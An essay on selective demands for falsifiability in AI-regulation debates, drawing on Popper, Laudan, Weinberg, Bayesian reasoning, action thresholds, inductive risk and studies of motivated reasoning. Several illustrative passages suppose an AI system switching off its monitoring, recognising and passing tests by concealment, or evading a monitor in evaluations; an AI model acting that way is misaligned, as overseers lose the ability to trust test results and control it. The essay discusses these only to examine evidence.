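# Selective Demands for Falsifiability in Debates over Regulating AI Risk

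## What it means for a claim about risk to be testable

In debates over regulating artificial intelligence (AI), people often reject a warning by saying that nobody can test it. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, made this objection in the title of their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

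A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, and it seems reasonable to apply it to public argument by asking anyone who warns of a danger to say what would prove the warning wrong. The demand is selective when it holds one claim to a stricter evidentiary standard than a comparable claim, with no relevant difference to justify it. An evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before people accept a claim or act on it. For example, an opponent of AI rules may dismiss a forecast of catastrophic AI risk (mass death, extinction or lasting loss of human control, caused by AI systems or their misuse) as untestable, and then assert that the rules would make the country lose its technological lead, which nobody can test before the vote either. Supporters of rules can do the same in reverse. Recognizing a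 selective demand requires knowing what falsifiability can reasonably require of a claim about risk, which is less than many people who invoke it assume.

### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to distinguish science from non-science, which he called the problem of demarcation. (American judges later used it to help decide which expert testimony to admit.) His rivals, the logical empiricists of Vienna, held that a statement is meaningful only if somebody could in principle verify it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this criterion classified statements poorly. It accepts "Unicorns exist" because finding one unicorn would verify the claim, even though no failure to find one could refute it. It also rejects "All swans are white" because nobody can inspect every swan, even though science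 is full of such statements and a single black swan would refute this one. Popper's model of good practice was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far starlight shifts as it passes the sun. The predicted shift differed from that of Newtonian mechanics, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory.

Popper's criterion rests on a logical asymmetry. No number of white swans proves the universal statement "All swans are white", but one genuine exception refutes it. A statement that something exists can be proved by one instance, but no search can refute it because nobody can look everywhere forever. On this view, scientific laws are prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which Popper restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine".

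The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, with no date given, is existential because it is about some unspecified future time. The claim that AI will never cause a catastrophe is universal because it is about all future times. A catastrophe would verify the first claim and refute the second, but no period without one, however long, could refute the first or verify the second. Read literally, Popper's criterion therefore classifies the undated reassurance as scientific and the undated warning as unscientific, whatever the evidence for either. This classification depends on the logical form of the two claims, not on any facts about AI.

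Popper did allow claims of existence a place in science. Chemists searched in vain for hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The bare claim that the element existed had been little use, but the predicted properties gave chemists something specific to look for. By the same reasoning, a warning of catastrophe gains testable content when it includes a mechanism that implies observable effects before the catastrophe.

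### What a date adds, and what a probability takes away

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2030.

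Adding a deadline to a prediction removes the asymmetry between the prediction and its denial, because both can then be confirmed or refuted at the same time. For example, if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031, "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030" is false and its denial is true.

Coxon, however, wrote "could". Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues for keeping that word when repeating the warning, because it separates a possible outcome from an inevitable one. The word also changes what would count as a test, since reaching 2031 without a catastrophe would not show that one had been impossible. Only Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe could be checked soon, and a decent anonymous survey would be enough. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned,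 which could also be checked.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), went further and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a clearer claim than "could", but no single outcome would refute it. If the figure is taken as exactly 10%, humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with the estimate, which gives it a 90% chance. Extinction would also be consistent with it, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

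Popper faced the same difficulty with coins, since a long run of heads never strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. Physicists reject such claims anyway, and Popper concluded that they can do so only by adopting a rule about how improbable a result must be before they treat it as ruled out. Such a rule works when there are many trials. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 44 independent events and none occurs, the probability of that record on the forecaster's own figures is below 1%, and it would be reasonable to stop relying on the forecaster. Extinction allows only one trial, and on Hubinger's estimate of 10% and a sceptic's of 0.1%, the probability of survival to 2036 is 0.9 and 0.999 respectively. Surviving those ten years would therefore shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1.11 in the sceptic's favour.

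### Four complaints behind one word

"Unfalsifiable" can stand for at least four complaints, which need different answers.

In Popper's sense, a claim is untestable if no observation could count against it. He used psychoanalysis as an example. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. Popper argued that a Freudian could explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation, so the theory ruled out neither act and predicted nothing. A warning about AI would be untestable in the same way if its proponent treated every harmful act by a system as proof of danger and every harmless act as proof of cunning.

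Another complaint is that a claim is untestable in time, meaning that it is falsifiable in principle but not before the decision it bears on must be made. A legislature that votes in 2027 cannot wait until 2036 to check Hubinger's claim about the decade, or to see how the proposed rules affect investment over the same period.

Sometimes the objection is that only the disaster itself would test the warning. Postponing the vote does not help here, because the decisive observation is the harm that the vote was meant to prevent. If the disaster is extinction, nobody would be left to record the result. The same is true of Marcus's denial, which only extinction would refute, so if this is a defect in the warning, it is also a defect in the denial.

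The remaining complaint is that the speaker will not say what would change their mind. Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and Davila Montenegro asks much the same of AI forecasters, who should set out their assumptions and explain which observations would alter the forecast. This demand is fair and easy to meet. But if a speaker refuses, someone else can still specify what would count against the same claim, so the refusal is a reason to trust the speaker less but a poor reason to think the danger is smaller.

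The test of a near-term claim about AI risk usually comes too late or is the disaster itself. The claim that "AI will cause mass deaths within ten years" is not empty, because ten years without mass deaths would refute it. But that evidence would arrive after the decision on whether to regulate, and the evidence confirming the claim would be the deaths themselves.

Even then, it may be possible to test parts of the claim earlier. Davila Montenegro breaks the forecast into steps: developers build dangerous capabilities, somebody deploys them, they defeat the safeguards, and humanity dies. Evaluators can examine some of the early steps without hurting anyone, for instance by testing whether a system can break into a simulated network or evade a monitor. But evidence that a system could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction. Multiplying guessed probabilities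 for each step can also mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked.

### Limits of the criterion

Nobody tests a theory on its own, because its predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the background conditions and the absence of human error. When a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be false, and the theory may still be true. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's laws implied. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where the planet must be, and discovered Neptune in 1846. Popper approved, because their assumption had produced a new prediction that could have failed. He contrasted this with the Marxism of his own day, whose followers, in his view, explained away failed predictions without making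 new ones.

The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a researcher predicts that a system will try to switch off its monitoring when it gets the chance, but in the test it does not. The researcher replies that the system recognised the test. The claim remains testable if the researcher then predicts that a better-disguised test will bring out the behaviour, much as astronomers explained Uranus's irregular orbit by predicting Neptune, because the result could count against the claim. Without such a prediction, the explanation makes the claim untestable. A developer who blames every alarming result on an unrealistic test should likewise predict what a more realistic one would show.

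The philosopher Larry Laudan raised a more damaging objection in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), which is that Popper's criterion counts any crank who makes a checkable false statement as doing science. Flat-Earthers, Big Foot searchers, astrologers and "the-world-is-about-to-enders" all qualify if they name some observation that would change their minds. A preacher's claim that the world will end next Tuesday, for example, is testable. Testability depends on what a statement means, and in Laudan's words it "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". Laudan also observed that people use such criteria as weapons, and that Popper had been out to "get" Marx and Freud. Laudan concluded that we should ask whether a claim is well founded, and that calling it "unscientific" has only emotive force.

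This matters in the AI debate because critics of AI warnings do infer "unfounded" from "unfalsifiable". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a premise-by-premise reconstruction of public arguments about AI risk, presents the investor Marc Andreessen's case this way: existential-risk arguments are "unfounded speculation" because they are both unfalsifiable and self-contradictory. If the arguments did contradict themselves, that would be a real reason to reject them. But if they were only unfalsifiable, then on Laudan's argument it would still be an open question how good the evidence for them is.

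Not all philosophers have followed Laudan in giving up on separating science from pseudoscience, and Massimo Pigliucci replied that they still debate how to do it. But one can want such a line without accepting Popper's criterion, falsifiability, which Norton (2025) rejects in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, the physicist Sean Carroll defends cosmological models that include unobservable regions, arguing that physicists judge them, like any other model, by how well they explain what is observable. Popper himself never held that unfalsifiable ideas were worthless. By his account, Copernicus's sun-centred system at first made no prediction that could have refuted it, and became testable only when later astronomers worked out how to test it.

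The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* draws the most useful distinction for policy. Officials need to be able to distinguish an environmental hazard supported by valid but still insufficient evidence from an alleged hazard with no valid evidence at all. Preventive measures may be legitimate in the first case. Because this distinction sorts claims by the evidence behind them, Laudan could accept it without reviving Popper's falsifiability criterion.

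### Questions that science cannot answer

Some questions of fact cannot be settled by testing, even when everyone involved is honest. In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called these questions "trans-scientific" because they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

In Weinberg's best example, high-dose experiments showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators had accepted, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg calculated that confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. Even if the experiment found no effect, it would show only that there was probably none, because no finite experiment can prove that something is completely harmless.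 A demand for proof of safety can therefore be as impossible to meet as a demand for proof of danger.

In another case, engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. They calculated this by multiplying the failure rates of components, with no guarantee that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Checking the figure directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that would not settle much, because if the estimate were exactly right, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accident.

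Weinberg described other obstacles besides expense. The subject may be too variable to predict, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis, or the question may be about values. Forecasts of AI catastrophe face all of these obstacles, because they concern a rare event whose failure modes have not all been identified, depend on decisions by particular people and governments, and involve a judgement about how much safety is worth. Weinberg advised answering every question that science can answer before handing the rest to politics and to adversarial hearings, where each side can cross-examine the other.

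People disagree about how large that remainder is for AI. A letter to *Minerva* with the same title as Weinberg's essay in that journal, *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters a good deal for AI, since research might answer some of the second kind before a decision is due. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, are less hopeful. They studied the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and asked what a formal model must include to be informative about the arguments for it. They took no side on whether the hypothesis is true, but worried that, real or not, the dynamics "might be invisible to current scientific methods". If so, failure to demonstrate the risk would be only weak evidence against it,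 though it would not be evidence that the risk is real.

### Evidence by degrees

The main alternative to Popper's all-or-nothing test is Bayesian reasoning. A person starts with a probability for a claim, called the prior, and revises it according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Popper rejected this approach because he denied that evidence can ever make a theory probable. Its advantage for decisions about risk is that people can use even inconclusive evidence to revise the probability.

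Suppose evaluators think a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they run it for a year with a clean record. Assume for simplicity that a safe system would always have a clean record. How much the evaluators should lower their estimate then depends on how often a dangerous system would have one too. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous. If 90% of the dangerous systems pass, then 90 dangerous systems and 900 safe ones pass, and the chance that a passing system is dangerous is 90 in 990, or about 9.1%, so the evaluators have learned very little from the year. If only half of the dangerous systems pass, the chance is 50 in 950, or about 5.3%.

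| Chance that a dangerous system shows a clean record | Probability of danger after one clean record | Independent clean records needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 9.1% | 23 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2 |

The last column overstates the value of repeated testing because it assumes that the tests are independent. A system that passed the first test by concealing something may pass the next twenty the same way.

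A sceptic can object that the 10% starting estimate is arbitrary. One who starts at 0.1% ends at 0.05% after the 50% test, about a hundred times lower than the evaluators' result. Bayes's rule separates this disagreement over the starting point, which it cannot settle, from the disagreement over how revealing the test was. People can often investigate the second by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the test catches.

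Probability theory also gives a precise form to Popper's complaint about the drowning child. An observation and its opposite cannot both support a claim. In the example where half of the dangerous systems pass the test, 950 of the 1,000 systems pass, and each of these has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. The other 50 fail, and all of them are dangerous. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 10%, the same as the prior. The two must match, because if both results would raise the estimate above 10%, the evaluators should have started with a higher one.

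A pass and a failure need not change the estimated probability of danger by the same amount. With the test that 90% of dangerous systems pass, a pass lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point, while a failure makes it certain that the system is dangerous. A person who is alarmed by failures and barely reassured by passes may therefore be reasoning correctly. Someone who counts a pass as further evidence of danger has to argue that dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones do, and must then count a failure as evidence of safety. The same rule applies to optimists. A developer who cites a year without incidents as evidence that its system is safe cannot also cite the next incident as evidence of safety because the staff caught it in time.

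## Telling a selective demand from a justified difference in standards

A person can weigh the evidence for each claim correctly and still treat the claims unfairly, by demanding a controlled trial for one and accepting an anecdote for another. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this an isolated demand for rigor. It is hard to spot because each objection may be good, and the unfairness is visible only by comparison with the claims the person didn't object to.

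### Heraclitus the cattle thief

Alexander took the main example from the philosopher John Perry. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice, because everything changes. Perry imagined a neighbour claiming Heraclitus's ox, arguing that it was no longer the animal Heraclitus had bought. He guessed that Heraclitus would quickly adopt a more practical idea of identity.

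Alexander reversed the roles and made Heraclitus a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he argues that identity does not exist, so the cows are not theirs. But when he puts the proceeds in a bank, he expects the banker to treat him as the same man next week. Alexander does not object to the theory itself. Heraclitus could live by it and own nothing, or admire it as a deep truth and still respect property. But he cannot fairly apply it to other people's belongings while exempting his own.

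In another of Alexander's examples, a "Science Czar" reviews research on the minimum wage. Economists find that a minimum wage helps the economy, with a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The Czar asks for 1%. They meet that standard, and the Czar asks for a randomized trial. They run one across every country in the world, and the Czar worries about unpublished studies. All of this is sound scientific caution. Then another team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the question settled.

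*Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor*, an essay that builds on Alexander's, describes a similar exchange about a cure for brain cancer. The critic objects to the sample size, the statistics, the scans and finally the word "cure". When the researcher points out that the same objections would apply to any drug, the critic replies that they are not talking about other drugs. Refusing the comparison is a bad sign, because the comparison would reveal the double standard.

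### A comparison test

Alexander's advice is to ask whether the speaker would apply the same argument to everything else. That can be turned into a procedure:

1. State the standard in general terms, without naming the disputed claim.
2. List comparable claims that the speaker accepts.
3. Apply the standard to those claims.
4. If they fail it, look for a relevant difference that explains why the speaker treats them differently.
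5. If there is no such difference, the demand is selective.

A legislator might dismiss forecasts of AI catastrophe because they cannot be tested before the vote, yet predict that an AI bill would drive developers overseas within ten years. Applied generally, this standard would have legislators ignore any forecast they cannot test before voting, including the one about developers.

The legislator might answer that economists have often observed how companies respond to regulation, whereas nobody has observed an AI system causing a catastrophe. This difference could be relevant if the earlier rules resembled the bill and the economists' predictions about them came true. But the legislator's standard is now that legislators should ignore forecasts of unprecedented events, and we have to test again whether the legislator applies it consistently. A legislator who votes to prepare for a nuclear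 war between great powers, which is also unprecedented, needs to identify a further difference to justify treating AI differently.

Supporters of AI rules are also making a selective demand if they insist that a developer prove a system harmless before releasing it, but accept without evidence that a licensing scheme would prevent disasters.

The first step is easier where researchers have already agreed on a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt defines "preference bias" as breaking a research community's conventional standards in order to reach a particular result. If toxicologists normally accept a 5% chance of a false positive, a company that insists on 1% for studies of its own product needs to justify the difference. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable convention, so people have to state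 a standard themselves, preferably before the results arrive, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends for assessments of AI systems. If the economists had made the Science Czar set his standard at the start, he could not have kept raising it.

### The action threshold

Treating two claims differently is not always unfair, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure against it costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The measure is worth taking when

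*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the measure is worth its cost. Weather forecasters use a version in which the measure prevents the whole loss, so *r* is 1. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so forecast users should protect themselves whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1.

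For a measure that costs $1 billion, the threshold varies enormously with the size of the loss and the effectiveness of the measure:

| Possible loss | Fraction of the risk removed | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | one half | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | one half | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 100% |

If two measures cost the same and each would halve a risk, someone who compares expected savings with cost may act on a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion and ignore a 10% chance of losing $10 billion. The first measure saves $5 billion on average and the second only $500 million, so this is not a double standard, even though the second harm is ten times as likely.

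The rule also affects how much evidence is enough. Suppose an official starts with a probability of 0.1%. To reach the 0.2% threshold, the evidence must be about twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. To reach 20%, it must be about 250 times as likely. So one rule, applied consistently, can require only weak evidence for one warning and very strong evidence for another.

The last two rows of the table matter to sceptics. A person can consistently accept that AI might cause a trillion-dollar loss and still reject a particular rule because it would barely reduce the risk. But the sceptic then needs evidence for that estimate of *r*, just as the person giving the warning needs evidence for *p*. The sceptic also needs evidence for any estimate of *C*. If the rule cost $100 billion and halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 20%.

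The formula works badly for extreme losses. As *L* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a sufficiently terrible outcome seems to justify action at almost any probability. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey noted this pattern of argument, which appears in Pascal's wager on the existence of God and in Socrates' defence of inquiry. In Socrates' case, if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking is rational even at odds of a thousand to one against finding it.

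In the AI debate, both sides can use this reasoning too easily. If high stakes justify accepting thin evidence of a catastrophe, an opponent of rules can say they also justify accepting thin evidence that rules might delay a medicine that would save a billion lives. Large stakes can lower the threshold, but people still need evidence about the harm itself to conclude that its probability is above that threshold.

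### Inductive risk

Similar reasoning applies when scientists decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel called this chance of error inductive risk.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that this is an ethical judgement. For example, we want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question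 in that form.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists give dioxin to rats and compare their cancer rate with that of untreated rats. If the toxicologists accept small differences as real, they will sometimes blame dioxin for cancers it did not cause, and regulators will act on false alarms. In a given experiment, requiring a larger difference reduces these errors but makes toxicologists more likely to overlook cancers that dioxin did cause, and regulators will then miss harms. A larger experiment can reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

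Douglas found that such judgements enter the science long before anyone announces a conclusion. A 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical became central to the regulation of dioxin. Pathologists evaluated its slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven who evaluated them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not agree and resorted to majority voting. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless, rather than cancerous, will cause fewer false alarms but more missed harms.

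The same study left open whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than untreated rats. But each dose was tested on only 50 female rats, too few to detect a one-percentage-point increase, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

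A strict standard of proof is not neutral, because it reduces false alarms but misses more harms. When an expert says that nobody has established a harm, it helps to ask how the expert weighed these two errors. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that holding regulation to too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

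### Whether scientists should leave the judgement to policymakers

Many philosophers have objected that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and let elected officials decide what to do. Jeffrey gave an early version of this reply to Rudner. Suppose a vaccine is probably free of live polio virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, at least one of them gets the wrong advice. The scientist would do better to give both the probability and let each decide.

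Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that this view had serious difficulties, some possibly fatal. Douglas replies, more practically, that the pathologists cannot leave decisions about borderline slides to officials, who never see them.

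*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can still avoid making the value judgement if they hedge enough. They can give a range, say what follows from each of several models, or in the extreme case admit that they do not know. A sufficiently cautious statement can be as certain as the statement that plutonium is toxic. Betz defends the ideal because he thinks elected officials, not experts, should decide how much risk the public will bear. Douglas had argued that even calling an estimate of uncertainty accurate enough is a moral judgement, because it assumes that any remaining error does not matter much. Betz thinks Douglas underestimates how well careful wording can avoid such judgements.

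The dispute continues. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but holds that science advisers must still make value judgements for practical reasons. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, again defends Jeffrey's side.

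This disagreement matters less than it may seem for recognizing selective demands, because both camps accept that somebody has to weigh the costs of error before anyone acts. They disagree about who should do it. Jeffrey's doctor and vet can fairly reach different decisions from the same probability. Betz's advice is also useful in practice, because if experts report their estimate separately from the threshold they would apply to it, other people can see whether they changed the threshold from one risk to the next.

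### Differences that can justify unequal standards

At least six differences can justify treating two claims unequally. A speaker can also use any of them as an excuse, and readers can usually tell by looking at whether the speaker applies it consistently in other cases.

| Difference | Why it can matter | Sign that it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A larger possible loss lowers the action threshold | The speaker ignores equally large losses on the other side |
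| Cost of the measure | An expensive measure needs a more probable harm | The speaker counts the costs of acting but not of waiting, or the reverse |
| Reversibility | People can correct some mistakes later | The speaker treats every rule as permanent and every product as recallable |
| Track record | Some kinds of forecast have often come true | The speaker remembers only the other side's failures |
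| Whether evidence can be had | Waiting helps if a test could change the decision | The speaker asks for a test that nobody can run in time |
| Limits on liberty | Coercion needs more justification than advice | The speaker accepts equally coercive rules elsewhere on weaker evidence |

Reversibility often, but not always, favours caution about a technology. Once a developer publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall the copies. A legislature can repeal a law, but repeal may not bring back a company that closed because of it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold for this sort of reason. An assessor should instead justify the evidence required by considering how severe the errors would be, who would suffer them, whether anyone could reverse them and what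 the alternatives are.

Track records are harder to use for new risks, because forecasters have not yet had a chance to be proved right or wrong about them. A missing record is a reason for uncertainty and should not count as a bad record.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a precise way to decide whether to wait for evidence, using two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not be reassuring enough to justify withholding treatment. A test is worth its risks only between the two. By the same logic, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about AI when somebody could get it in time and it might change the decision. If nobody could get it in time, insisting on it amounts to deciding not to act, and anyone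 who insists on it should defend that decision directly.

Collecting evidence also takes money and effort. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends starting with less burdensome evaluations and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. It acknowledges that weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden is still an open problem.

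The difference that opponents of AI rules most need to get right is how much a measure restricts liberty. It is reasonable to want more evidence before banning a system than before requiring its developer to publish test results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this difference to argue that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But the same reasoning applies to coercive measures in general, so someone who relies on it should want similar evidence for a compulsory quarantine, for example.

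### Limits of the comparison test

The person who picks the comparisons can strongly influence the result. A supporter of AI rules will compare AI catastrophe with pandemics, which governments prepare for, while an opponent will compare it with an alien invasion, which they don't. Alexander's own comparisons are open to this complaint. The journalist Matt Yglesias had argued against humanitarian air strikes by saying that the money would do far more good if spent on preventing malaria. Alexander replied that Yglesias would never demand that public television pass such a test. But supporters defended the strikes as a way to save foreign lives, which makes malaria prevention an obvious alternative, and nobody defends public television on that basis. It helps to use several comparisons, including some chosen by the person accused of making a selective demand, and to say in advance what makes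 a claim comparable.

A speaker can also rig the standard by wording it so narrowly that it covers only the disputed claim. This is always possible because any two claims differ in some way. The best protection is to ask for the reason behind the standard, because a reason will usually apply to other cases too.

Another common mistake is to infer a double standard from statements by different people. If one opponent of a bill calls forecasts worthless and another predicts that the bill will ruin the industry, neither has necessarily applied a double standard. To show that someone has, a critic has to compare the person's demand for falsifiability with claims that the same person accepts.

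Even a fair charge of double standards does not show that the disputed claim is true. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor* illustrates this with the Bates method, a set of exercises that supposedly improve eyesight. Critics warned that people who try it might drive without their glasses or neglect proper eye care. The essay argues that similar complaints apply to glasses, which drivers can also forget and which might put people off laser surgery. But the critics also pointed out that there is no good evidence that any training changes how the eye refracts light. That objection is enough on its own, though the unfair ones made it easier to dismiss.

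Showing that an opponent of AI regulation relies on an untestable forecast about investment does not change how well supported the forecast of catastrophe is. The opponent could become consistent by taking both forecasts seriously or by giving up both.

A standard can be consistent and still be a bad one. A legislator who ignored every forecast that nobody could test before the vote would pass the comparison test, but would also have to oppose preparing for a pandemic caused by a virus that does not exist yet.

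## Experiments and citation studies on how standards shift

Psychologists have tested for double standards by showing people evidence that differs only in whether they will like the conclusion. If people judge the unwelcome version more harshly, their standard of evidence seems to depend on what they want to be true. Most of this work concerns older controversies such as the death penalty and climate change, so applying it to AI is an inference.

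### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told volunteers that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a test strip, which was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some volunteers believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. Like Alexander's Science Czar, the volunteers checked less when they liked the answer. Those who thought the result was bad news took longer to accept it, were more likely to repeat the test, and thought of more reasons why it might have gone wrong.

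In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm views, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side could claim the better method.

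The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found a deterrent effect and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. After reading both studies and criticisms of each, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more, and opponents said they favoured it less. Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart.

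Later researchers have reproduced the lopsided ratings, but the conclusion that the evidence drove people apart looks wrong. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the deterrence study 3.2 points above the other one, almost the same gap as in 1979, and opponents rated it 2.8 points below. These participants also reported moving apart. But everyone in the 1979 experiment had read evidence on both sides, so there was no control group to show the evidence's effect. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read.

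People's own reports of how much they have changed their minds are also a poor measure. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization over capital punishment in people's reports of their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarization as real but infrequent. So a person who calls an alarming test of an AI system badly designed may still come away slightly more worried.

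People's standards for who counts as an expert also shift with the expert's conclusions. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 US adults the credentials of fictional scientists at leading universities and asked whether each was an expert. Some participants read that the scientist considered the danger of climate change well established, and others that he thought it was too early to say. On nuclear waste, he concluded either that burying it deep underground was safe or that it was hazardous. Participants with egalitarian and communal values were more likely to recognise him as an expert when he warned of danger, while those who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more likely to do so when he did not.

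### When doubting unwelcome evidence is reasonable

The main objection to these experiments is that a surprising conclusion can be a good reason to doubt the evidence for it. If a kitchen scale shows that an apple weighs nine kilograms, the scale is probably broken.

The same reasoning can reproduce the death-penalty ratings without bias. Suppose half of all studies on deterrence are sound and half have flaws a reader cannot see. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50%. A reader who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters will expect 82% of sound studies to find deterrence (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but only 50% of flawed ones. If a study finds deterrence, the reader should put the chance that it is sound at 82/(82 + 50), or 62%. If it finds none, the chance is 18/(18 + 50), or 26%. A reader who is 90% sure of the opposite should reverse these ratings.

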